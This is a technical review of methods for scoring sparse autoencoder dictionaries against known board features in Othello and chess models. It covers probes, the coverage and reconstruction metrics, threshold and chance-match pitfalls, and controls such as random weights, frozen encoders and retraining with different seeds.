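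Some useful labels come from the game records rather than the rules, such as chess players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was 90.5% accurate on the deeper model and 69.3% accurate on a model with random weights. The trained model never received the ratings, so it must have inferred something about skill from the moves.

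### Readable information may be unused

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's moves change as predicted. When Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one disc in this way, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors under the rules for the altered board. Predictions made without the intervention averaged 2.72 errors against the same board.

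Karvonen did something similar in chess by deleting a piece that the model was about to move. Before the deletion, about 41% of moves were legal on the board without that piece. Afterwards, 92% were legal for the deeper model and 90% for the smaller one. In one example, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct in the probe outputs.

These experiments are good evidence that the models use the board, but they don't show that every prediction depends on it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of an Othello game, the model sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and simpler rules may be enough. Yet changing the model's representation of the board in late positions still changed the predicted moves, so the model may use several methods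 at once.

### One board or many partial rules

A model can also build a readable representation of the board from many narrow rules. Cao and colleagues summarise two studies that looked for such rules in Othello-GPT. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, 2024) found a neuron that activates after a move that traps the opponent's discs, and then updates the model's representation of their colour. Singh, Wen and colleagues (*Automatically finding rule-based neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025) fitted a decision tree to each MLP neuron to predict its activity from the true board. Each tree lists conditions, any of which is enough to activate the neuron. Neurons that detect whether a move would trap discs were mostly in layers 5 and 6.

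This is compatible with the success of linear probes, because many rules can add their results to the same direction in the residual stream. But a sparse autoencoder might learn either the total or the separate contributions. Suppose ten rules each account for a different tenth of the cases in which a square is "mine", and each rule gets its own latent. Each latent would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 would be 0.18. A linear probe could add up all ten contributions and reach an F1 of 1.

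A model's partial rules may also be inconsistent with one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the world model implicit in a generative model*, tested whether Othello models treat a board the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. According to Cao and colleagues, a model trained on random legal games did so, but one trained on championship games did not. It predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

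Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and the board can be read from it almost perfectly, while it probably relies on memorised patterns. Simpler tests had already raised doubts about training on championship games. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the championship model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on random games. The best non-linear probe on the championship model was wrong on 9.4% of squares. A reference list of board states is therefore a fairer test of a dictionary for the model trained on random games than for the championship model.

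### Checks before training a dictionary

- Labelling frame: Try several ways of describing the same state, and compare linear probes for each. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by using only activations from just before White's move, where "mine" always means White. They also left out pieces on their starting squares, because a latent could predict these from the move number alone. When they included them, board reconstruction from the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.
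- Layer: Probe every layer, since features become readable at different depths. In Othello-GPT, probes could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step, but needed several more layers to read the owner of each disc equally well. In chess, the board was most readable after layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16, and the players' skill after the last layer. Papers also number layers differently: layer 5 in Cao and colleagues is the sixth layer.
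- Token position: Choose positions where the label has a clear meaning. The chess model reads one character at a time, and there is no definite board halfway through "Nf3". Karvonen and colleagues therefore measured the board at the full stop after each move number. Cao and colleagues dropped the first position of every Othello game because its activation is about 13 times as long as the others.
- Model quality: Test whole games as well as single predictions. When Cao and colleagues let Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, 11.5% contained an illegal move, even though its top prediction is almost always legal. It also helps to test for memorisation. Li and colleagues removed all games with one of the four possible openings from the training data, and the retrained model still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

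## Scoring a dictionary against a list of known features

Once probes have confirmed that a model represents the features on a reference list, researchers can train a dictionary and compare it with the list. With 8,192 latents and 768 chess features, there are more than six million latent-feature pairs to check, so a program has to do it. Small choices in the scoring method can change the result considerably.

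### From activations to yes-or-no answers

A known feature is either present or absent, while a latent's activation can be any number from zero upwards. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count latent i as on at position x when

f_i(x) > t × max_i

Here f_i(x) is the latent's activation, max_i is its largest activation in the data, and t is a fraction. Using a fraction of the maximum makes latents with different scales comparable. The researchers tried values of t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. At t = 0, any nonzero activation counts. Raising t keeps only the stronger activations, which usually raises precision and lowers recall.

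The maximum depends on a single position, so one outlier can distort the threshold. If a latent's usual activation is 2 but it once reached 40, then at t = 0.1 it must exceed 4 to count as on, and it will count as off almost everywhere.

A careful comparison then goes as follows:

1. Split the games into two sets. Whole games have to stay together, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical.
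2. On the first set, compute the precision, recall and F1 of every latent for every known feature at each threshold.
3. Choose the matches and the threshold using these results.
4. Compute the final scores on the second set, without changing any choices.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Coverage measures whether the dictionary has one good latent for each known feature. For a reference list G, the formula is:

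coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ_g max_i,t F1(i, t, g)

For each known feature, the program finds the latent and threshold with the highest F1, then averages these scores over the list. The average is 1 only if every feature has a latent that predicts it perfectly. Latents that match none of the listed features don't affect the score.

Board reconstruction allows many latents to share the work. Karvonen and colleagues assume that a useful latent is reliable when it is on, even if it is often off when the feature is present. On 1,000 training games, they label each latent with every known feature that it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. One latent can have several labels, for instance if it detects a common arrangement of pieces. On 1,000 other games, they rebuild each position with this rule:

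predicted_g(x) = 1 if any latent labelled g is on at x, and 0 otherwise

They compare the predicted board with the true one and average over all N test positions:

board reconstruction = (1/N) × Σ_x max_t F1(predicted board at x, true board at x)

Empty squares don't count, so a position where no labelled latent is on scores 0 instead of getting credit for all its empty squares.

### How the two scores can disagree

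Suppose that a known feature is present in 200 of 1,000 positions. A latent is on in 50 positions, and the feature is present in 49 of them. Then:

precision = 49/50 = 0.98

recall = 49/200 = 0.245

F1 = 2 × 0.98 × 0.245 / (0.98 + 0.245) = 0.39

Suppose the dictionary has four such latents, each on in a different set of 50 positions. Together they are on in 200 positions and correct in 196, so their joint precision, recall and F1 are all 0.98. If no other latent does better, this feature adds only 0.39 to the sum for coverage, even though the reconstruction rule detects it almost perfectly.

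In chess, Karvonen and colleagues report that many of their latents detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent detects the knight precisely but misses every knight on f3 without that pawn. Researchers call it feature splitting when several narrow latents each detect part of one known feature in this way. The best dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained had a coverage of only about 0.5 in both games, but a board reconstruction of 0.85 or more.

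If coverage is low but reconstruction is high, the dictionary contains the information, but checking whether there is a knight on f3 requires reading several latents. The two scores don't show whether this is due to the dictionary or the model. The model may store configurations of pieces, in which case a dictionary that split them into single pieces would describe it less faithfully.

Coverage can also be high when reconstruction is low. A latent that is on in 220 positions and correct in 190 has a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.90. It would give excellent coverage but add nothing to reconstruction, because its precision is below 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues found a milder case with the feature "the player to move can give check". The best latent had an F1 of 0.54, but few latents were precise enough to be labelled with that feature.

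The 0.95 rule also doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt board is 95% correct. Suppose ten latents are all on in the same 95 positions where the feature is present, and each is also on in five positions where it is absent, with a different five for each latent. Each latent has a precision of 0.95, but at least one is on in 95 correct positions and 50 wrong ones, so their combined precision is 0.66. Large dictionaries with many overlapping latents are the most vulnerable to this problem.

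### One threshold or many

The coverage formula allows each known feature its own threshold, but in describing the metric, Karvonen and colleagues say they tried ten thresholds and kept the best coverage score, which suggests one threshold for the whole list. Among later papers, *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) chooses a latent and a threshold separately for each chess feature, while Cao and colleagues use one threshold for all the features.

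Using a separate threshold for each feature can never lower the coverage score, and can raise it. Suppose the best latent for one feature has an F1 of 0.9 at t = 0 and 0.5 at t = 0.2, and the best latent for another has an F1 of 0.5 at t = 0 and 0.9 at t = 0.2. Coverage is 0.9 with separate thresholds and 0.7 with a shared one. Coverage scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the thresholds were chosen in the same way.

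The choice of threshold matters more for board reconstruction. The formula, taken literally, uses the best threshold for each test position, which requires knowing the true board. It is safer to choose one threshold on the training games and use it for every test position.

### The best of thousands

Coverage uses the best latent out of thousands, and some latents will score well by chance. Suppose a known feature is present in 10 of 10,000 positions, and each of 8,192 latents is on in 10 positions at random. About 80 latents will overlap with the feature at one position, which gives them an F1 of 0.1. The chance that some latent overlaps at two positions and scores 0.2 is better than one in four. On new positions, the same latent would nearly always score 0.

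Scoring the chosen latents on new games removes this advantage. Karvonen and colleagues describe separate training and test games for board reconstruction, but not for coverage. If they used the same games to choose and score the latents, their coverage scores are somewhat too high. The effect should be small for common features and larger for rare ones.

A latent can also have perfect precision by chance. If a feature is present in a fifth of positions, a latent that is on in only three positions has a 0.2³ = 0.008 chance of matching the feature every time. In a dictionary of 8,192 such latents, about 65 would get the label by chance. Cao and colleagues require a latent to be on in at least 10 positions, which cuts the chance to about one in ten million. But for a feature that is present half the time, the chance is still one in 1,024, so about eight latents in the dictionary would get the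 label by chance.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if positions were independent. A knight can stay on f3 for twenty moves, so ten correct positions may all come from one game and amount to little more than one observation. Requiring matches in a minimum number of different games would be better.

The same problem arises when researchers train hundreds of dictionaries and report the best one. Scoring only that dictionary on a third set of games gives a fairer estimate. Some false matches will persist even on new games. For example, a latent that tracks the move number will match a feature that is common in openings just as well on new games, so researchers need separate controls to rule that out.

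### Rare features and AUROC

Some studies count a latent as a match if its AUROC exceeds a cut-off such as 0.9. This rule can accept poor detectors of rare features. Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 positions, and a latent is on in all 100 and in 495 of the other 9,900, always at the same strength. Its AUROC is 0.975, but only 100 of the 595 positions where it is on have the feature, so its precision is 0.17 and its F1 is 0.29.

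The same cut-off would reject the latent in the earlier example that was on in 50 positions and right in 49. If that latent has the same strength whenever it is on, its AUROC is only 0.62, because it is off in most of the positions with the feature. An AUROC cut-off therefore favours latents that rarely miss the feature, even if most of their detections are wrong, and discards the narrow but reliable latents that board reconstruction depends on.

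F1 has a different problem, which is that its baseline depends on how common a feature is. If a feature is present in a share p of positions, a latent that is always on has precision p and recall 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A predictor that is active at every position gets an F1 of 0.02 for a feature present in 1% of positions, 0.33 for one present in 20%, and 0.67 for one present in half. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore impressive for a rare feature but below this baseline for one present half the time. Researchers should report each feature's frequency alongside its F1, or subtract the baseline from the score.

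### Precision without recall

A latent with 98% precision may still miss nearly every case of the feature it detects. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate their paper with latents whose precision is above 0.95, including one that detects a certain kind of pin. They also report that the best single latent for pins in general has an F1 of 0.33. With an F1 no higher than that, a latent whose precision is at least 0.95 has a recall of at most 0.20, so it misses at least four out of five pins.

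Such a latent may still be a good detector of one kind of pin, and the researcher should describe it as that.

### Averages that hide different things

Coverage is a macro average, so every feature counts equally however often it occurs. A micro average pools the individual predictions first, so common features count for more. Suppose a dictionary perfectly detects one feature that is present in 900 positions and completely misses another that is present in 10. The macro-averaged F1 is 0.5, but the micro-averaged F1 is 0.99 because the dictionary made only 10 mistakes.

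Papers also compute the board reconstruction score in two ways. Karvonen and colleagues compute an F1 for each position and average them, while Cao and colleagues pool the squares from all positions and compute a single F1. Suppose one board has 5 pieces, all detected, and another has 30 pieces, of which 10 are detected, with no false detections on either. The boards' F1 scores are 1 and 0.5, so averaging gives 0.75, while pooling the squares gives 0.60.

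Even a macro average depends on how the researchers divide concepts into features. The list of strategic features in chess contains 14 concepts. Two of these, the squares the opponent threatens and the squares the player can move to, have 64 features each, while a fork or a pin is a single feature. If every feature counts equally, as in the formula, those two concepts make up 128 of the 140 features, and finding every pin would raise a dictionary's score by less than 0.01. Separate scores for each concept, which Karvonen and colleagues also provide, are more informative here than the average.

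### Is the highest possible score 1?

According to Cao and colleagues, coverage in Othello can't exceed 0.667. They say that the scoring program of Karvonen and colleagues has three features for each square ("mine", "yours" and "empty"), which makes 192. It ignores the 64 features for empty squares but still divides by 192, so a perfect dictionary would score

128/192 = 0.667

Cao and colleagues left their own scores uncorrected so that they could compare them with the earlier ones.

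This conflicts with what Karvonen and colleagues wrote in 2024. They list only 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 features for Othello, and they report a coverage of 0.99 for linear probes, which would be impossible with a ceiling of 0.667. They may have calculated the probes' score separately. In both games, the probes' coverage and reconstruction scores are the same, which would be a surprising coincidence if the two scores were calculated differently.

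Karvonen and colleagues report a coverage of about 0.27 for a model with random weights, which is also weak evidence for the larger divisor. On average, a given Othello square holds one of a given player's discs about a quarter of the time, so a latent that was always on would have an average F1 of about 0.4. Multiplying this by 128/192 gives about 0.27. The match may be chance, and the discrepancy remains unresolved.

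With a divisor of 128, the best Othello dictionary's coverage would rise from 0.52 to 0.78, and the gap between dictionaries and probes would shrink by more than half. Comparisons between Othello dictionaries scored by the same program would not change.

Chess could have a smaller version of the problem. Pawns never stand on the first or last row, so 32 of the 768 features can't occur. The researchers also ignore pieces on their starting squares, which removes another 32. If the program counted these 64 features as zeros, a perfect dictionary would score 704/768, or about 0.92.

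Anyone who reuses such a program can find the highest possible score by running it on a fake dictionary whose latents are copies of the true labels. If the fake dictionary scores below 1, no real dictionary could score higher than it did.

### Whether the scores separate good dictionaries from better ones

Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096 on board coverage and board reconstruction, even though they looked no better on the usual measures, L0 and loss recovered.

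Differences between autoencoder designs are less clear. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same two scores on the chess model and found no significant difference between the Matryoshka design and four others at an L0 of up to 150, the range in which each design scored best. Above 150, the Matryoshka dictionaries did somewhat worse, possibly because 150 active latents is a lot for activations of only 512 numbers.

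Such comparisons have to hold sparsity fixed. Cao and colleagues found that L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808 across eight designs, each with its default settings. They then picked a dictionary of each design with an L0 near 219, and reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The score can therefore separate dictionaries of similar sparsity. However, this comparison doesn't show that the design caused the difference, because the dictionaries came from two research groups that had scaled the activations differently before training.

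### Decision trees over several latents

Coverage scores one latent at a time, and the reconstruction rule can only join latents with "or", but detecting some features may require joining them with "and". Suppose a feature is present in 100 positions, and latents A and B are each on in all of those and in 100 other positions, which differ between the two latents. Each latent has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so neither would get a label for reconstruction, even though the feature is present exactly when both are on.

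A decision tree can find such combinations. It classifies an input through a series of tests, such as whether latent A is above 0.3, and the result of each test determines the next one. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) used decision trees on two transformers whose input is a maze written as a list of connections between cells, with a semicolon after each.

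The researchers first looked for latents whose activations differed between mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for only some connections. The relevant latents didn't all change by the same amount, and other latents changed too, because adding or removing a connection can change the path through the maze. The researchers then trained a decision tree for each connection, which used all the latents at the semicolon to predict whether the connection was there. They used 10,000 examples per connection, half with it and half without.

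In one transformer, a single latent was enough to identify a connection almost perfectly. In the other, the trees used two latents, one specific to the connection and one that appeared in the trees for all connections. Coverage would have scored only the better of the two and not shown that the other latent was involved.

The equal split makes accuracy easy to interpret, since guessing gives 50%, but it can overstate how well a tree detects a rare feature. If a tree is right 99% of the time on both halves, but the feature is present in only 1% of real cases, about half of the tree's detections will be wrong.

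Like non-linear probes, trees can compute features that the model never computed, such as a disc's colour from its owner and whose turn it is. Limiting the tree's depth and reporting how many latents it uses make this risk easier to judge. The tree's final score, like a single latent's, needs to be measured on new games.

### Decision trees over game properties

A tree can also work in the opposite direction, predicting a unit's activation from properties of the game. Singh and colleagues fitted such trees to the Othello model's neurons, and the same procedure could describe latents. Their trees received 320 yes-or-no properties: the state of each square (64 × 3), the latest move (64) and which discs it flipped (64). They trained the trees on 6,000 games and let each tree check at most four properties in a row.

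One version of the tree predicted the neuron's exact activation, and the researchers scored it by R², the share of the variation in activation that the tree accounts for. The other predicted only whether the neuron was on, defined as above 10% of its maximum activation, and they scored it by F1. In layer 5, R² exceeded 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Trees did better than two simpler methods, a weighted sum of a few properties and a standard rule-learning program.

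Coverage measures how much of the reference list the dictionary captures. A dictionary could have perfect coverage of 128 board features and still contain thousands of latents that nobody understands. Trees over game properties would reveal those latents, because they measure how much of each latent's activity the list can explain. They can also describe a latent that responds to a combination nobody had listed, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine".

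A tree could fit a neuron well by using properties that merely occur together with the ones the neuron uses. Singh and colleagues therefore compared the properties in each tree with those the neuron appeared to use, judging by its weights, and the trees agreed with the weights better than the simpler methods did. They also switched off the neurons whose trees matched a pattern that makes a move legal. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern did. The neurons seem to contribute to the moves their trees describe, but in most cases the model still had other ways to find the move.

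A poor fit is harder to interpret, because a tree limited to four questions can't fully describe a neuron that activates only when five conditions hold at once, even if all five are on the list.

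## Controls that separate recovery from coincidence

Scoring latents on new games exposes chance matches, but a latent can match a known feature on every new game without reflecting anything the model learned. The feature may be visible in the input, or almost any large set of directions may score just as well. Researchers test these explanations by repeating the experiment with one part replaced by something random. A match counts as recovery only if it holds on unseen data and scores higher than the controls.

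### Random weights in the board-game models

The random-weights control replaces the transformer's weights with random numbers and keeps the games, the autoencoder training and the scoring the same. Any remaining matches can't come from something the transformer learned.

Karvonen and colleagues ran this control for board positions in both games. In chess, the control's best coverage was 0.11 and its best board reconstruction was 0.01, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the trained model. In Othello, the control's scores were 0.27 and 0.08, compared with 0.52 and 0.95.

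Board reconstruction separates the trained and random models much more clearly than coverage does. Coverage gives some credit for any common feature, such as discs in Othello, because a latent that is always on gets a respectable F1 for it. Such a latent has a precision of only about 0.25, so it adds nothing to board reconstruction. An untrained network gets an Othello coverage close to 0.3, so a score of 0.3 does not by itself show partial success.

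In chess, always-on latents can't explain the whole coverage score of 0.11. A board has at most 32 pieces, so the average feature among the 768 is present in at most 4.2% of positions, and always-on latents would have a coverage of at most 0.08. The rest probably comes from the text of the game, since even a random network preserves some information about which characters have appeared and how long the game has lasted.

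### What the input supplies by itself

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, ran a similar control on the smallest version of ESM-2, a transformer trained to predict hidden amino acids in proteins. They compared its latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. For the control, they shuffled the values within each set of weights, then trained new dictionaries. They counted a latent as a match if its F1 for some concept exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

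The shuffled model produced no matches, while the trained model produced up to 2,548 in a single layer. But the shuffled model still had hundreds of latents that were each strongly associated with one type of amino acid. This is because each token is an amino acid, and even a shuffled network gives similar vectors to each occurrence of the same token. So a latent for glycine isn't evidence that the model has learned any biology, even if its F1 is high.

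Simon and Zou tried 20 autoencoders per layer for the trained model and six training settings per layer for the shuffled one. This slight imbalance is unlikely to matter, since the trained model had thousands of matches and the shuffled one had none.

Language models seem to give the opposite result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored descriptions of them by fuzzing, the test that uses single highlighted tokens. Trained and random models had similar scores in many settings. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed a trained model a fresh random vector in place of every token.

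The latents in trained and random models differed in how widely their activation was spread over distinct tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed lower in random models, where latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens. These latents resemble the latents for single amino acids. A description such as "the word 'however'" is easy to write and predicts the activations well, so it gets a high score.

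Heap and colleagues suggest that board games give a different result because concepts in language tend to be rare, while a useful chess concept such as a fork may not be. This may be part of the reason, but the difference in scoring seems more important. Any latent that someone can describe gets a good explanation score, while coverage and board reconstruction test for features that a single token usually doesn't reveal. If Simon and Zou had used explanation scores, the amino acid latents from their shuffled model would probably have scored well too.

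A randomised model is a stricter control when its weights match the scale of the trained ones. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the weights from before training did. Shuffling the trained weights also preserves their scale.

### Random directions in the dictionary

A second control keeps the trained transformer but prevents part of the autoencoder from learning. Korznikov and colleagues used three versions:

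- Frozen decoder: every latent keeps its random starting direction, while the encoder learns freely.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.

They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives their results for BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. The dictionaries have 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, and were trained on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

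| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this as a near tie, with the controls scoring 0.69 against the trained dictionary's 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But these figures use the best control for each test, and no single control matched the trained dictionary on every test. Across two language models, three layers and two autoencoder designs, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per dictionary, the other comparisons could have missed real differences. Still, a trained dictionary ought to beat a partly random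 one by more than this, and the researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31. When Korznikov and colleagues did this, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681, so the decoder's freedom to learn explains only part of the result.

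For board games, the frozen encoder is the most useful of the three controls. Coverage and board reconstruction depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder could therefore still learn a perfect detector for a knight on f3, whereas a frozen encoder has only thousands of random directions with adjustable thresholds. If the frozen encoder matched the known features as well as a trained dictionary did, the matches would show only that the dictionary was large.

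The frozen encoder also had clearly lower explanation scores. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5), while the trained dictionary averaged 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and completely random autoencoders less formally on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They looked at the images that activated each autoencoder's latents. Some trained latents in two of the four layers responded to clearer concepts, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

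### Activations built from known directions

When a dictionary lacks a latent for a known feature, neither of these controls can show whether the autoencoder could have found it. Researchers can test this on synthetic activations, which they build by adding up directions they chose.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge measured recovery in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) by finding the dictionary direction most similar to each true direction, then averaging these similarities. With a suitable L1 penalty, autoencoders recovered the true directions almost completely, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* confirmed the result on synthetic data, but noted that the original method had struggled on real models.

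By contrast, three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested found only 7–9% of the directions when some directions were much more common than others, though the two experiments differ in several ways.

Crowding may be the most important difference between the two datasets. Conjecture's data had two directions per dimension, while Korznikov and colleagues had 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. If 20 directions are active at strength 1, the interference along an inactive direction is typically about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45. About 1.3% of the inactive directions will then seem to be active at strength 1 or more. With 3,200 directions, that is about 40 false signals, twice the number of true ones. With 200 directions, which is two per dimension as in Conjecture's data, there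 would be about two false signals.

The newer data also contained much rarer features. The most common was active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million, so ignoring the rarest barely affects the reconstruction loss. Rare features are not the whole explanation, because Conjecture's data also had unequal frequencies, as well as correlations between features, which the newer data lacked.

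Tuning and scoring differed as well. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge could see which L1 penalties recovered the true directions, which is impossible with a real model. They warned that too low a penalty gives accurate reconstructions but poor recovery. Korznikov and colleagues also gave their autoencoders an advantage by setting the dictionary size and L0 to the true values. But they counted a direction as found only if its similarity exceeded 0.8, while Conjecture's average gives partial credit.

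Finally, the autoencoder designs differed. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test the older L1 design on their synthetic data, where TopK did far better than the other three designs they tested. On SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated, TopK also did best, with an average similarity of 0.64–0.83 compared with 0.31–0.50 for the others. However, partly frozen TopK dictionaries came close to trained ones on Gemma-2-2B, so TopK's advantage may not carry over to real activations.

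The chess list has 768 features for 512 dimensions, or 1.5 per dimension, which is closer to the easier experiment. But the model also represents an unknown number of things that aren't on the list.

### Training the dictionary again

A good latent could also be an accident of one training run. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries that had both found the true directions would agree. Dictionaries trained on language models often disagree. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different latents.

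Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how agreement depends on the amount of training data. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a dictionary trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as reproducible if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

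On Gemma-2-2B, the share of reproducible latents rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million for BatchTopK, and from 28.4% to 47.3% for ReLU. But at 5 million tokens, the scores for loss recovered and sparse probing were already close to those of the full dictionary. Two dictionaries can therefore get similar scores with mostly different latents. In one badly aligned pair, the first latent responded to the word "average" and the second to mathematical formatting.

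The dictionaries were trained on different amounts of data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed. They may even have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently. With different seeds, the agreement might be even lower.

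*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained with different seeds and finds that the stable latents account for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Together, though, they occupy regions of the activation space that reappear across seeds, so they are not pure noise. Each run seems to divide these regions differently.

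Similarly, one chess dictionary might split "knight on f3" by whether there is a pawn on e4, while another splits it by whether White has castled. Few of their latents would match, but both dictionaries could reconstruct the knight's position equally well. A claim that dictionaries recover the board therefore requires a score that stays high across seeds, while a claim about a particular latent requires that latent to reappear.

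A reference list of known features makes it easy to check whether recovery depends on the random seed. Researchers can train several dictionaries with different seeds, score each against the list, and report how many features have a high-scoring latent in every dictionary.

### Raw neurons and supervised probes

If a model's own neurons matched known features as well as a sparse autoencoder's latents do, the autoencoder would be unnecessary. Simon and Zou tested ESM-2's neurons, the 320 dimensions of its activations, against Swiss-Prot concepts. At most 46 neurons in any layer matched a concept, and they covered up to 15 different concepts, compared with up to 143 for the latents.

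The dictionaries had more matches partly because each had 10,240 latents, 32 times the number of neurons. At best, about 14% of neurons and 25% of latents matched a concept. The latents' wider range of matched concepts is better evidence for the dictionaries, though having more latents also increases that range. Comparing each dictionary with 10,240 random directions would control for its size.

Linear probes, which learn from labels, provide the upper comparison. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, probes scored 0.98 on both measures in chess and 0.99 in Othello. Almost everything on the list was therefore linearly readable, and the dictionaries failed to isolate part of it. Combining the two comparisons gives a more informative score:

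share of the gap closed = (dictionary − random weights) / (probe − random weights)

The best dictionaries closed 43% of the coverage gap in chess and 35% in Othello. For board reconstruction, they closed 87% of the gap in chess and 96% in Othello. If a dictionary's Othello coverage cannot exceed 0.667, as Cao and colleagues believe, the Othello coverage figure rises from 35% to 63%.

### The controls and their results

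| Control | Rival explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights in board-game models | The matches need no learning by the transformer | Mostly ruled out: Karvonen and colleagues got a board reconstruction of 0.01 in chess and 0.08 in Othello, with coverage of 0.11 and 0.27 |
| Shuffled weights in a protein model | The input alone supplies the matches | Ruled out for database concepts, but not for single amino acids (Simon and Zou) |
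| Random weights in language models | Latents are easy to describe even without learning | Often true: Heap and colleagues got similar explanation scores for trained and random models |
| Partly random dictionaries | Any large dictionary would score as well | Not fully ruled out: Korznikov and colleagues found small gaps on several tests, but no control matched the trained dictionary on all of them |
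| Synthetic activations | The autoencoder can't find directions that exist | Depends on the data and design: almost complete recovery for Conjecture, but 7–9% for three of four designs in 2026 |
| Repeated training | A latent is an accident of one run | Often possible: at 50 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues could reproduce 29% of BatchTopK latents and 47% of ReLU latents |
| Raw neurons | The model's own neurons match as well | Unlikely: neurons matched at most 15 protein concepts, and latents up to 143 |
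| Linear probes | The features are missing from the model | Ruled out for board positions, where probes scored 0.98–0.99 |

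## Othello and chess models that see only the moves

Models trained on records of Othello and chess games provide the most direct evidence on recovery, because exact labels and accurate linear probes are both available. Yet published results range from 9 of 180 features matched to a board reconstruction score of 0.95.

### Early attempts, 2023 and 2024

In *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, Girit and Rezaei (2023) trained some of the first dictionaries for Li and colleagues' Othello model and compared them with dictionaries of the same size for Pythia-70M, a small language model. With 8,192 latents, the squared reconstruction error at the deepest layer they compared was 0.744 for Othello and 0.148 for Pythia. They suggested that a game that requires many steps of reasoning is harder to split into sparse parts. But squared error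 also grows with the size of the activations, so the Othello model's error may have been higher because its activations were larger.

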